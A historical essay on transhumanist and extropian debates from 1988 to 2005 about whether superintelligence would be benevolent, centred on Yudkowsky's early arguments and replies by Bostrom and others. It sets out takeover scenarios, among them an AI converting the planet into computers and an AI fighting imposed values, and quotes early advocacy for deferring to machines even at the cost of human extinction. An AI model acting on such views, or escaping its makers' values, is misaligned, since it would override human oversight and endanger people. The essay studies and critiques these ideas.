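# Why extropians and transhumanists expected superintelligence to be benevolent, 1988–2005

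## The people, the mailing lists and the question they argued about

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological and mental limits, above all those on lifespan and intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, but the modern movement took shape in California in the late 1980s, around a home-made magazine and then an email list. Its members argued about life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), nanotechnology, space settlement, free markets, and what would happen when machines became more intelligent than people. Many of them expected that to go well. They and the writers they read gave several quite different reasons for thinking so between 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, and 2005, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*.

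### From *Extropy* to SL4

Max More, then named Max O'Connor, came to Los Angeles from Britain to take a doctorate in philosophy. According to a profile in The Observer (1995), he was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. *The Politics of Transhumanism* reports that he founded a journal with another graduate student at the University of Southern California. The other student was Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow and had coined the word "extropy" in January 1988 as a counterpart to entropy. Morrow (1997) recalled in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* that he wanted a term for movement towards greater information, and avoided "negentropy" because it already had a narrow technical meaning.

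The first issue of *Extropy* appeared in August or September 1988 in fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website. The second issue carried More's review of *Mind Children*. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page on the magazine, lists seventeen issues up to 1996, with six articles by J. Storrs Hall, four by Nick Szabo and two by Moravec himself. People who adopted More's philosophy called themselves extropians. They were transhumanists with strong libertarian views, and More kept revising their set of principles, which favoured optimism, self-transformation and rapid technical progress.

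More and Bell formed the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to the closure notice by its president, Natasha Vita-More (2006), *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*. Some histories give 1992. Around the time of the founding, the movement grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*. The institute ran five conferences between 1994 and 2001. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote at the second, in Santa Monica in June 1995. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) told prospective members that the institute's busiest service was the Extropians email list, which dated from 1991.

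Timothy May, a very active contributor to both the Extropians list and Cypherpunks, a well-known list for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography, recalled that the Extropians list carried more traffic for most of 1993 (May 1996, *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*). When subscribers complained of noise, the managers tried rating posters and setting quotas on posts, which May thought did more harm than the noise. He left by early 1994. That June a subscriber, NetSurfer (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded the list's own weekly statistics, which showed 24 messages from 21 people, and joked about how quiet it had become since May left. By January 1996 May had heard that the list was carrying less than one message a day.

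The mailing list revived after July 1996, when the institute moved it to a new server and opened it to the public. The regulars of the mid-1990s included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, Alexander Chislenko, and Anders Sandberg, who studied neuroscience in Sweden. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who wrote his first essay on the Singularity in November 1996, later became one of the most insistent voices.

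In early 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to win the subject some academic respect. More than fifty people commented on drafts of its founding FAQ. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in over a hundred countries, many times the size of the early extropian circle.

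Meanwhile, Yudkowsky wanted a forum for people who already took superintelligence seriously. He had devised a scale of "future shock", and the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* invited readers to find the highest level they could face with "calm acceptance". The SL4 list was named after level four, the top of the scale. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts its creation around 2001, but that is too late, because in October 2000 Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, mentioned comments he had already traded with Goertzel on SL4. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky was research fellow, was founded in July 2000.

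### Superintelligence, the Singularity and uploading

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human mind. List members also called it a "Power" or ">AI". The usual reason for expecting one came from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would therefore surpass them at designing machines. It could build a machine better than itself, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Some transhumanists hoped to reach superintelligence by intelligence amplification (IA), which means enhancing people until they are superhuman.

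The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that science-fiction writers were the first to run into it, as "an opaque wall across the future". More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it in much the same way, though he ascribed the belief only to "some of us". Other writers used the word for the very rapid transformation that would follow once an AI began to improve itself. Anyone who takes the Singularity to be a limit on prediction, but also predicts that the minds beyond it will be kind, has to explain how he can make that prediction.

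Uploading means copying or moving a human mind into a computer. Under the proposal, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices and imaging them with powerful microscopes. They would use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. The person's memory and personality would carry on as software, in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived. If both were true, a human being could become a superintelligence.

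### Why would it treat people well?

Anyone who expected superintelligence to be benevolent needed a reason, because it might lack the restraints that keep most people from harming others most of the time. These are laws, the threat of retaliation, mutual need and fellow feeling. A machine far smarter than people might evade the laws, fear no reprisal and need nobody's labour, and it would lack the fellow feeling that people evolved unless somebody built it in. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), the source of the word "robot", had already depicted a robot workforce destroying its makers.

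The reasons fall into four families:

- It would be wiser: a mind that understands more will understand morality better, and will act on what it understands.
- It would be our heir: intelligent machines are humanity's offspring, "mind children" in Moravec's phrase, and will carry on what their parents began.
- It would be us: people will merge with their machines or upload themselves, so there will be no separate party to fear.
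- It would gain more from peace: trade and respect for property pay better than violence, even for the strong.

One person could hold several of these arguments at once, but their premises have little in common, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the others. The argument from wisdom works only if there are moral truths to discover and discovering them changes conduct. The argument from peace doesn't require machines to feel goodwill, only to calculate that they would lose more than they gained by fighting. It fails if humans have nothing the machines want and no way to seriously harm them in a fight. The argument from merger depends on whether people can keep up with the technology. The argument from inheritance may offer no protection to the humans then living, since a machine could be a worthy heir to human culture and still do nothing for them.

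Participants also made three kinds of claims about superintelligence, often switching between them without saying so. They predicted how the machines would behave, for instance that they would be kind. They judged whether an outcome, such as machines replacing humanity, would be good. And they recommended a course of action, usually building the machines soon.

None of these follows from the others. A person can predict that machines will displace humanity and think this is good, much as parents hope their children will outlive them. Another can expect a superintelligence to be kind but still advise delay, because being wrong would do so much harm. A third may have no idea how it will behave but urge haste because he fears nuclear war or a nanotechnology accident more. Yet More combined a forecast and a recommendation when he wrote in his principles that extropians "foresee and encourage"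 ever smarter technology.

Members of Yudkowsky's first mailing list could call for a fast Singularity without arguing that it would be good. Yudkowsky announced the list in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) as a forum for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Its charter excluded discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle", along with philosophy, ethics and morality in general, though a member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. Yudkowsky called the excluded questions entirely legitimate and directed them to the Extropians list. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) is also about means, and sets out the technologies, efforts and resources needed to reach the Singularity. A call for speed on the list is weak evidence of what its author thought machines would do to people, because the rules discouraged members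 from saying.

### What survives of the argument

The Extropians list was private from 1991 until the summer of 1996, and nobody could forward a post without its writer's permission. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, therefore thought that no one would ever publish the old messages, because anyone who tried would need consent from "a ton of people" or take the blame for publishing without it. He supposed that the privacy had let subscribers speak without their employers finding out. Someone who had taken part in the decision to keep the list private replied to Freeman and confirmed that this was one consideration. The public archive began with the new server in July 1996. Some later accounts start the open record in 1998, but it includes messages from 1996 and 1997.

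More gave two answers about whether messages from the list's private years survive. In *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, posted on 3 August 1996, More (1996) wrote that there was no archive for the first five years. In June 1999 another subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, repeated that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied in capital letters, comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) told him in the same thread to relax, saying that he had "practically all of it" and believed at least a couple of other people did too. The simplest explanation is that in 1996 he meant an archive others could consult. If so, a few people still had the early messages in 1999.

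A point that looks new in a 1997 post may have been familiar by 1993, so historians can't use the public archive to establish who thought of something first. Eugene Leitl, a subscriber, complained in August 1996 about how little technical discussion the list carried by then. He was sure that the closed archive held excellent technical material, as he wrote in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*. The magazine fills part of the gap. An amateur historian of the movement, known online as Deku-shrub, has collected most of the issues from 1988 to 1996 and put them on the web.

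For the period after July 1996, the difficulty is the number of messages. In March 2026, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covered about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Adrian Tymes then pointed out extropy-chat, the list that replaced the original after technical trouble, and adding it brought the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. One reader estimated that extropy-chat begins about a year and a half after a widely used copy of the older archive ends, which leaves a gap between the two.

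The two thousand authors far outnumber the couple of hundred people who were in the movement at the start of the decade, and many of these authors may not have been extropians. In May 1998 the institute split the list in two. Subscribers had already debated the idea in the autumn of 1996, according to an exchange with More that December. More (1998), in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, described the open list as a place for "Extropian, non-Extropian, and anti-Extropian alike", where even the basics were up for debate. Paid-up members got a second list, where they could discuss ideas in depth without having to defend their shared values. Because committed members could talk there instead, the open archive over-represents people who enjoyed arguing about first principles.

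It also over-represents people who wrote often. The 130,000 messages average 65 per author, but with averages like this, a few people have usually written thousands and many have written only once or twice. Even in the quiet week of 1994, three of the 21 posters wrote over a third of the text, and More alone wrote 18 per cent. Subscribers who only read the messages left no record of their opinions.

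Superintelligence was not the main subject of the *Extropians* list in an ordinary month either. The index for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages, and only a dozen or so of its several hundred subject lines mention AI, robots or the Singularity. Others concern gun laws, copyright, genetically modified rice and anti-ageing supplements. (The index also dates its last message to 7 February 2036, so the dates on individual posts need some care.) SL4 was much more focused, and Yudkowsky kept it that way on purpose. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) warned newcomers that it was a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one, with advanced topics given priority over going through the basics again. If an elementary objection is missing from SL4, the moderation may be the reason.

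## The argument that greater intelligence brings better morality

In November 1996 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that superintelligent machines would be good because they would work out what goodness is. To get from a machine's intelligence to people's safety, anyone making this argument has to establish four things:

- Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. This is moral realism.
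- A superintelligence would discover which ones.
- Having discovered them, it would act on them. Part of the support for this comes from moral internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it.
- Acting on them would be good for human beings.

Yudkowsky admitted early on that he couldn't prove the machine would act on the moral truths it found, and by 1998 he no longer claimed that moral truth would favour people. Another subscriber, Eric Watt Forste, had reached a similarly hopeful conclusion in September 1996 without assuming that moral truths exist.

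### Erasing what evolution installed

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites* a web essay meant to emphasize the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and the futility of discussing life after the Singularity. Four days later, he nevertheless discussed the motives of such beings in reply to another subscriber, who had traced all his own goals back to the drive to survive. Yudkowsky answered that a Power would have no use for such a drive, since nobody could threaten it.

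He gave "morality" and "ethics" his own meanings. By morality he meant the instincts that evolution gave people, including racism, self-righteousness and the urge of the young to overthrow their elders. A Power would see that these were absurd and delete them. By ethics he meant what a mind could reason out for itself. The Powers would "deduce the Meaning of Life" and build their motives around it. If human life had any true meaning, they would know at once and would upload and upgrade everybody. They wouldn't fight one another, because the right side in any dispute would be obvious to all of them.

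Part of the argument was that natural selection produced human aggression, so a mind that had not evolved that way, or that could edit its aggression out, would have no reason to be aggressive. On 2 December Yudkowsky used this argument against people who feared that the Powers would regard humans as insignificant. He attributed their fear to an evolved paranoia about being replaced, and saw no reason why the Powers should share it.

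He was right that a machine need not be jealous or hungry for status. But fellow feeling evolved too. On 18 December Yudkowsky himself listed love and honour, along with self-righteousness, as emotions that had evolved to maximise inclusive fitness (an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry). A machine that deleted all these emotions would lose people's motives for sparing one another as well as their motives for attacking one another. Its behaviour would then depend on whatever replaced them.

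Yudkowsky's replacement was an impartial ethics that "regards all sentients symmetrically", which the machine would find by reasoning. In his post of 2 December, he argued that any mind built around goals has an ultimate goal by which it judges the others. A sufficiently intelligent mind would question all its goals, including the ultimate one, and so begin to search for the correct goal. He thought humans already do something like this on a small scale when they join nunneries and give up reproducing for a goal they consider higher.

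Within two weeks of announcing that the Powers would be ethical, he conceded that he couldn't disprove the existence of Powers that weren't bound by ethics. Whether a Power obeyed the ethical system it had worked out would depend on how far it could redesign itself and how its "pleasure centers" connected to the rest of its mind. He believed, though he called this "just my professional opinion", that any Power intelligent enough to threaten humanity would obey its ethical system.

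### Why Yudkowsky feared fixed values

In December 1996 a subscriber remarked that superintelligence need not bring refined values, and therefore suggested leaving certain values "inerasably etched on the newborn power". Yudkowsky replied in capital letters that this line of thought was the greatest known danger to humanity. He ranked it above nuclear war and "gray goo", the runaway replication of microscopic machines, which might leave some survivors.

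He gave three reasons. First, a Power's ethics would depend on its ability to override its own emotions, and a goal that it could not override would cripple that ability, leaving a godlike intellect with "the emotional maturity of a flatworm". Second, the Power would eventually try to get around the restriction, and so would fight its makers inside its own mind. It would almost certainly win, and it might end up hating them. Third, if the restriction held, people might live under a well-meaning dictatorship that nobody could challenge, as in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", where robots built to keep people from harm forbid them to do almost anything.

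The fear of a revolt rests on an assumption that Yudkowsky didn't defend. He pictured a Power with purposes of its own, restrained by a requirement to protect humans. But if the machine wanted to protect humans more than anything else, it would have no motive to escape. A person can resent a rule because it frustrates his other desires, and Yudkowsky gave the Power a similar psychology on the same list where he accused others of projecting human psychology onto machines. The dictatorship is a better objection because it doesn't require resentment. If its makers described its goal badly, a machine could ruin people's lives by pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

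Damien Sullivan (1996) answered Yudkowsky's warning the next day in *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human*. He called it "rather extreme", but he was more interested in whether values improve with intelligence. He granted that humans have a wider range of values than animals, so beings beyond humans might have more complex values still. But he had seen no evidence that human geniuses have more complex values than other people, and he pointed out that a mind can have complex values without being ethical.

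Sullivan's two comparisons support opposite conclusions, and the one between people is the better test. Animals and humans differ in their inherited drives as well as in intelligence, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of intelligence. A genius and an ordinary person have roughly the same drives. But the test is limited, because the gap in intelligence between them is tiny compared with the gap between either and a Power.

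In December 2004, long after abandoning the view that superintelligences must be benevolent, Yudkowsky still called it a fallacy that human intelligence has nothing to do with morality. His parents and others had kept repeating this claim to him, and he suspected that years of arguing against it had made him prone to his mistake about AI. Even if clever people do behave better on average, they are applying their cleverness to sympathies that nearly everyone is born with, and a machine might have no such sympathies.

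### Forste's machine with many projects

Forste's argument did not appeal to moral truth. In September 1996 a subscriber wrote that an AI a million times faster than a human brain might pose as "a perfectly decent machine" while steering society by subtle suggestions, and that a malicious one could annihilate humanity within decades. Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, agreed that a superintelligence bent on destroying civilisation could do it, but doubted that any superintelligence would keep that goal.

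Forste imagined a machine that valued destruction for its own sake but also had many other projects. Human help would be useful for many of these, and every step towards destroying civilisation would set them back, so the machine's other values would compete with its desire to destroy and weaken it. He thought bloodlust in people worked the same way. In a modern society, random violence is a poor way to get sex, money and power by consent, and the desires for those usually outweigh bloodlust. Forste allowed that this restraint is weaker where violence is routine, and suspected that superintelligence would strengthen it. The brightest people he knew of liked to pursue many unrelated projects at once, and he didn't think anyone had much to fear from a mind like that. He wondered whether he was refusing to see a danger and asked for "solid counterarguments".

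Dan Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future*, suggested that a superintelligence might decide to increase its computing capacity as much as possible because this would best serve its goals. Clemmensen could think of many goals for which this would be true. The machine might then convert all available resources into computers, "wiping out humanity as a trivial side effect".

Forste's damping process doesn't apply to Clemmensen's machine, because the machine doesn't value destruction. Having many projects may make matters worse. If a machine is proving theorems, modelling galaxies and composing music, each activity goes better with more computing power, so the projects that were supposed to check one another all give the machine a reason to acquire more. They would restrain the machine only if some of them required people, or if one of them was to keep people alive. Forste took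 the need for people from human life, where even the most ruthless person depends on others for food and company, but a machine able to turn a planet into computers might not depend on anyone.

Forste's claim is reasonable for an early stage, when a machine still needs human workers and factories, because a plan that destroys them would then be bad on almost any set of values. His argument gives no reason to expect this to remain true once the machine no longer needs them.

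### Would arbitrary goals fade away?

*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) disputed the expectation that a superintelligence would keep an arbitrary goal, such as a craving for computing capacity. Yudkowsky argued that in a mind that keeps rewriting itself, every goal has to survive each change to the mind's architecture or its picture of the world. The mind can work out a goal again if there are reasons for it, but an arbitrary goal that fades at any stage won't come back, because nothing else supports it. "Truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies," he wrote, and he held that questions of morality are questions of truth.

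He thought there was an 85 per cent chance that, above some level of intelligence, the rational goals become certain to win, at least in any AI that humans could design. He was nearly certain that they would win in practice even if no such level exists. He called it "very slightly plausible" that arbitrary goals, including those programmed by people, would survive, and he accused people of wishful thinking if they expected to enjoy chocolate after the Singularity. As evidence, he cited a long tradition of people somewhat more intelligent than average replacing evolution's goals with their own.

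The argument treats a goal as a kind of belief. A false belief is unstable in an intelligent mind because evidence can show that it is wrong, as when a bridge someone thought would hold collapses. It isn't clear what could show that a liking for chocolate is wrong. A person can know why evolution gave him a sweet tooth, agree that nothing in the universe justifies it, and go on eating chocolate. Goals supported by reasons would outlast others only if there were correct goals for reasoning to lead to, which again assumes moral realism. Without moral realism, a mind that keeps rewriting itself might keep its goals or drift to others, and drifting would not bring it closer to being good.

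In February 1999 Yudkowsky tried to do without that assumption, asking readers to suppose that morality was subjective. An AI would still need no initial goals, he wrote, because any system that can reason about its own reasoning can make choices. He argued that since choices follow from knowledge, the AI's choices would change as its intelligence grew, and that "an absolutely constant goal system is a chimera". But he added that such an AI might come to believe in objective morality, in self-preservation or in whatever its programmers had told it. Without assuming moral realism, he still predicted that a machine's goals would change, but no longer what they would become.

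### Yudkowsky's wager

By the end of 1998 Yudkowsky had an argument for building a superintelligence that was meant to hold whatever the probability that life has a meaning. In a simpler version from February 1997, he put the chance of creating an objectively justified goal at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on his mood. If everything turned out to be meaningless, he wrote, people could commit suicide at leisure, but they would feel stupid if they had done it too early. He compared this with cryonics, saying that a 10 per cent chance of revival was reason enough to sign up.

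The full version came on 3 December 1998, after another subscriber, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked him for the chain of logic that led him to seek the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1998) began with a mind that has no goals. Either every possible goal has zero value, or at least one has some value. Call the chance of the second possibility *p*. The expected value of any choice is then

*p* × (its value if some goal matters) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

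The last term is zero for every choice, so it cannot favour one choice over another. What remains of each choice's value is multiplied by *p*, which doesn't change which value is larger if *p* is above zero. One may therefore act as if something matters. Yudkowsky did not know what mattered, but he thought a superintelligence could find out and would then do what was right: "I don't see anything else for a superintelligence to do." On this argument, one should therefore build a superintelligence.

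Set out as a table, the wager has four outcomes:

| | Build a superintelligence | Don't build one |
|---|---|---|
| **Real value exists** | It discovers what is valuable and acts on it | People go on guessing and may never find out |
| **No real value exists** | Nothing is gained or lost | Nothing is gained or lost |

Building is better than not building in the top row and no worse in the bottom row. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to the bottom-left outcome, in which the machine becomes certain that nothing matters, its goals collapse, and it stops acting.

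In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay he wrote years later to explain what was wrong with his old reasoning, Yudkowsky reconstructed how he had used the wager against people who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity. He had argued that either wiping out humanity was right, so there was nothing to complain of, or nothing was right, so there was no reason not to build the machine. Clemmensen's machine fits neither case, because it kills everyone for computing capacity whether or not that is right.

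The dilemma overlooks that machine because the table has only two rows. At least two more belong in it:

| | Build a superintelligence | Don't build one |
|---|---|---|
| **Real value exists, but knowing it doesn't motivate** | The machine may know what is right and pursue something else, destroying what is valuable | People keep whatever value their lives have |
| **Value depends on human minds** | The machine may follow values of its own, and people may lose what matters to them | People keep what matters to them |

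In both of these rows building may be the worse choice, and neither row cancels out.

### Knowing what is right and not doing it

In a December 1998 message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered, Bostrom was willing to believe that a sufficiently intelligent being could tell good from bad, but he argued that whether it would act accordingly would depend on how altruistic it was. He observed that some very intelligent humans are wicked, and saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He concluded that designers should build strong moral drives into a superintelligence and tie them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

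The wager therefore depends on moral internalism, which is easy to miss because the debate used "externalism" in two senses. Yudkowsky called his philosophy "Externalism", by which he meant that morality is a reality external to people's opinions and that nobody yet knows what it is. Moral philosophers use the word for the view that someone can sincerely judge an act right and feel no pull towards doing it, which internalism denies. Bostrom was an externalist in the philosophers' sense. Yudkowsky was a realist who assumed internalism, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he identified that assumption as a central mistake. He had thought of "should" as "a kind of purely abstract essence of compellingness", so that any mind which derived a "should" would have to obey it.

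In January 1999 Yudkowsky had come close to making this true by definition. He wrote that by objective morality he meant an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals "and which motivates superintelligences". The next day he offered a shorter definition, "the set of choices made by an SI". Under this definition a superintelligence can't act wrongly, but it could still kill people. Clemmensen's machine would be acting morally if it converted the planet into computers, because it would have chosen to do so. Yudkowsky hoped that all superintelligences would make the same choices, or at least all rule out some of them. His definition makes killing people immoral only if he was right about that and killing people is among the choices they all rule out.

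Internalism alone does not show that a superintelligence would act morally. It holds that moral judgements provide some motivation, but other motives can outweigh it, as they do in anyone who believes he should give more to charity and doesn't. Yudkowsky's argument that arbitrary goals fade away was meant to solve this problem by leaving nothing to compete with the moral motive. Internalism also applies only to a mind that makes moral judgements of its own. An anthropologist can learn which acts a tribe considers sacred without considering them sacred herself. On 7 December, Bostrom (1998) credited superintelligences with this sort of understanding, writing that they could work out whatever moral system people have and how people meant it to apply to particular cases. A superintelligence would still need a strong desire to live by that system, which somebody would have to provide.

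The argument requires both moral realism and internalism. If only realism is true, a superintelligence could understand morality perfectly and still ignore it. If only internalism is true, it would act on whatever it judged to be right, but there would be no moral truth for it to discover, so it could sincerely conclude that more computing capacity is the highest good.

Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's remedy was more dangerous than the problem it was meant to solve. He asked whether Bostrom could define "human", and imagined a careless definition that kept people alive for ever but forbade them to upload or relieve their boredom, so that they screamed without end. He argued that any errors in the starting values might cancel out as the machine grew more intelligent, in which case nobody needed to choose the values. Otherwise the errors would build up into madness, and nobody could choose the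 values well enough to prevent it. He gave a 1 per cent chance that imposed values could produce a paradise where the alternative was extermination, and even then somebody would have to prohibit the enhancement of human intelligence or impose the same values on people. He concluded that programmers should have an AI seek correct answers rather than "a particular set of answers".

Bostrom admitted that getting the values wrong could kill everyone, but he thought a catastrophic future unlikely and preventable. Designers could, for example, add a clause letting humans and their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. The disagreement is about whether moral questions have correct answers, and whether a machine that found those answers would act on them. On 4 December Yudkowsky had told Bostrom that if morality did not bind superintelligences "we have a REAL problem",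 and that he saw no way to find out except by trying it, although a failed trial might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

### Value that depends on human minds

Hal Finney treated a moral system as a computer program that takes a situation and a list of possible actions and ranks the actions. Because there are infinitely many such programs, he asked how anyone could single out one as the absolute moral system. Yudkowsky answered that there are also infinitely many possible descriptions of the world, yet people believe that one of them is true. He admitted he knew of no good reason why either an objective morality or an objective reality should exist, and hoped a superintelligence would discover the explanation for both.

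Much of Yudkowsky's case depended on comparing morality to physical reality. Bostrom had suggested that "good" is a word in a human language, so nobody should be surprised if its meaning has something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky rewrote the passage as the speech of someone five hundred years ago who defended his belief in a flat Earth by saying that "true" is a human word too. The parody works only if something makes moral beliefs true or false, as the Earth's shape does for beliefs about its shape. Sailors who are wrong about that shape end up in the wrong place, but Yudkowsky named no comparable failure that a mind with the wrong morality would suffer.

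If moral facts do depend on human minds, the wager fails, as Fabulich (1999) showed in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He objected that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" do not exhaust the possibilities when "value" means value for everyone, because a goal might have value to one agent and to nobody else. If an AI broke Fabulich down for spare parts, the AI might rate the result as good and Fabulich might rate it as bad, and both would be correct if value is relative to the agent. Fabulich should then oppose building the AI. This possibility stays in the calculation because, unlike the case where nothing matters, it gives people definite reasons to act.

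Yudkowsky replied the same day that the passage Fabulich was attacking was out of date, and that he had separated his design for an AI without fixed goals from the idea of objective morality. The AI assumed only that one option in any choice was the most correct, and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. By allowing that addition, Yudkowsky conceded Fabulich's point. His reply explains how a machine could make choices without being given goals, but not why Fabulich should want the machine to exist.

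A formula that includes the missing cases shows what has to be estimated. Let *p* be the chance that there are moral truths independent of human minds, *m* the chance that a superintelligence which knows them acts on them, and *q* the chance that value depends on human minds. Let *G* be what is gained if the machine acts on the truth, *L* what is lost if it knows the truth and ignores it, and *H* the average loss to people if value depends on them and the machine goes its own way. The advantage of building over not building is then

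*p* × [*m* × *G* − (1 − *m*) × *L*] − *q* × *H*.

Only the remaining possibility, that nothing matters to anyone, does not affect the result. For example, if *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.3 and all the gains and losses are 1, building is the better choice when *m* is 0.9 (a result of +0.1) and the worse one when *m* is 0.5 (−0.3). The decision depends on how likely the machine is to act morally, which the two sides already disagreed about.

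Bostrom also attacked the claim that nobody knows anything about morality. He thought that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people knew a few simple moral truths, he argued, they could use them to judge plans for the Singularity. For example, it would be right to wait a year if the delay greatly improved everyone's chances of surviving. Yudkowsky would say only that such torture was "with at least 90% probability, not right", though he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't morally care when the Singularity came, so long as it was within the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry because he thought that the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

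That is a serious argument for speed, but it differs from the wager, which was supposed to make it unnecessary to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to kill people. This argument requires that estimate because it compares the danger of waiting with the danger of building.

### If moral truth went against people

In September 1996, Bostrom (1996) doubted Hanson's suggestion that AIs could police one another and listed three ways the first superintelligence might turn out bad. Its programmers might make a mistake, a bad group of people might build it for military or commercial purposes, or there might be "moral convergence". By this he meant that sufficiently intelligent beings might come to share the same values, perhaps because values are in some sense objective, and might "just see the truth that to annihilate humans is for the best". In that case, he added, perhaps people should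 let it happen.

In Bostrom's example, moral realism is true, and a machine discovers the moral truth and wants to act on it, but everyone still dies. If every sentient being counts equally, and the matter in human bodies and cities could support far more minds in another form, even an impartial machine might have a moral reason to use it that way.

Yudkowsky came to agree. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (September 1998), he recalled having been sure that "the Powers will be ethical" and called his earlier dream "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". In *Singularity Analysis* he wrote that he had had no idea what "ethical" meant and had not realised that the ultimate good might involve breaking humanity down for spare atoms. He now thought humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligences needed atoms, whether they valued humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force.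 If they needed atoms and did not value humans, everyone would die. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and his opinion of them changed from month to month.

Yudkowsky didn't expect human restraints to survive in a superintelligence. In March 1999 he argued that people evolved honour because they make mistakes, want different things and can hurt each other. He followed a rule never to use humanity for spare atoms, whatever arguments he heard, because a mortal mind could be wrong about such arguments. Since the rule depended on his fallibility, it would not bind a superintelligent version of himself. He still expected superintelligent machines to do what was right, but thought they might not keep a promise.

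In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained why he would still defer to superintelligences, a principle he called "the sovereignty of intelligence". He thought that practically everyone in history, including his own past selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong because nobody had yet discovered the necessary arguments. He expected that at least as many arguments remained undiscovered, so he concluded that present-day people should not overrule a mind that could find them. By then he thought it "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical, but unknown whether super-ethical meant kind. He even described a "Shiva-Singularity", in which the machines exterminate humanity, as a goal that all of humanity might still share, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

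The history of human error is a good reason to consult a wiser mind but a much weaker reason to give one power, because it doesn't show that the wiser mind would answer honestly or act on its own answer. Yudkowsky was prepared to go further than consulting. He had written in January 1999 that if it came to a choice between "Us or Them", he was with Them. He had also told Bostrom that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

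Bostrom replied that Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom, and that he would not vote for it. He argued that the universe had enough resources to spare some for humans who refused to upload, and that keeping them alive was a wise "moral insurance policy" in case human life turned out to have great value. He thought people should put a premium on human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, simply because they want to survive.

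## Moravec's case for robots as humanity's heirs

By 2000 Yudkowsky could imagine accepting human extinction if superintelligences judged it right. Hans Moravec had accepted it years earlier, for reasons that did not depend on moral truth. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children and thought people should willingly leave the future to them.

Moravec built his first robot when he was ten, and in 1980 he helped set up the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) brought his idea of robots as humanity's heirs to a wide public and was published in six other languages. He developed the idea through the 1990s in papers, interviews and a second book, *Robot* (1999). He had enthusiasts among the extropians, and More (1996), in *Moravec interview in Rage*, told them on their list where to find an interview he had just done with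 Moravec.

Moravec predicted in *Robot* that intelligent machines would "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values" (quoted in The Futurist's *Robots*, 1999). He also held that people should accept giving way to such heirs, as parents accept that their children will outlive them. Either claim could be true without the other, because machines might share human goals and still be unwelcome as replacements, or be welcome without sharing them.

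### From lizard to human in forty years

In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) expected a personal computer to match the human brain in about forty years. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the retina. The brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second. A desk computer of the time had about a millionth of that power. The computing power that a dollar could buy had grown a thousandfold every twenty years since 1900, and at that rate it would grow a millionfold in forty.

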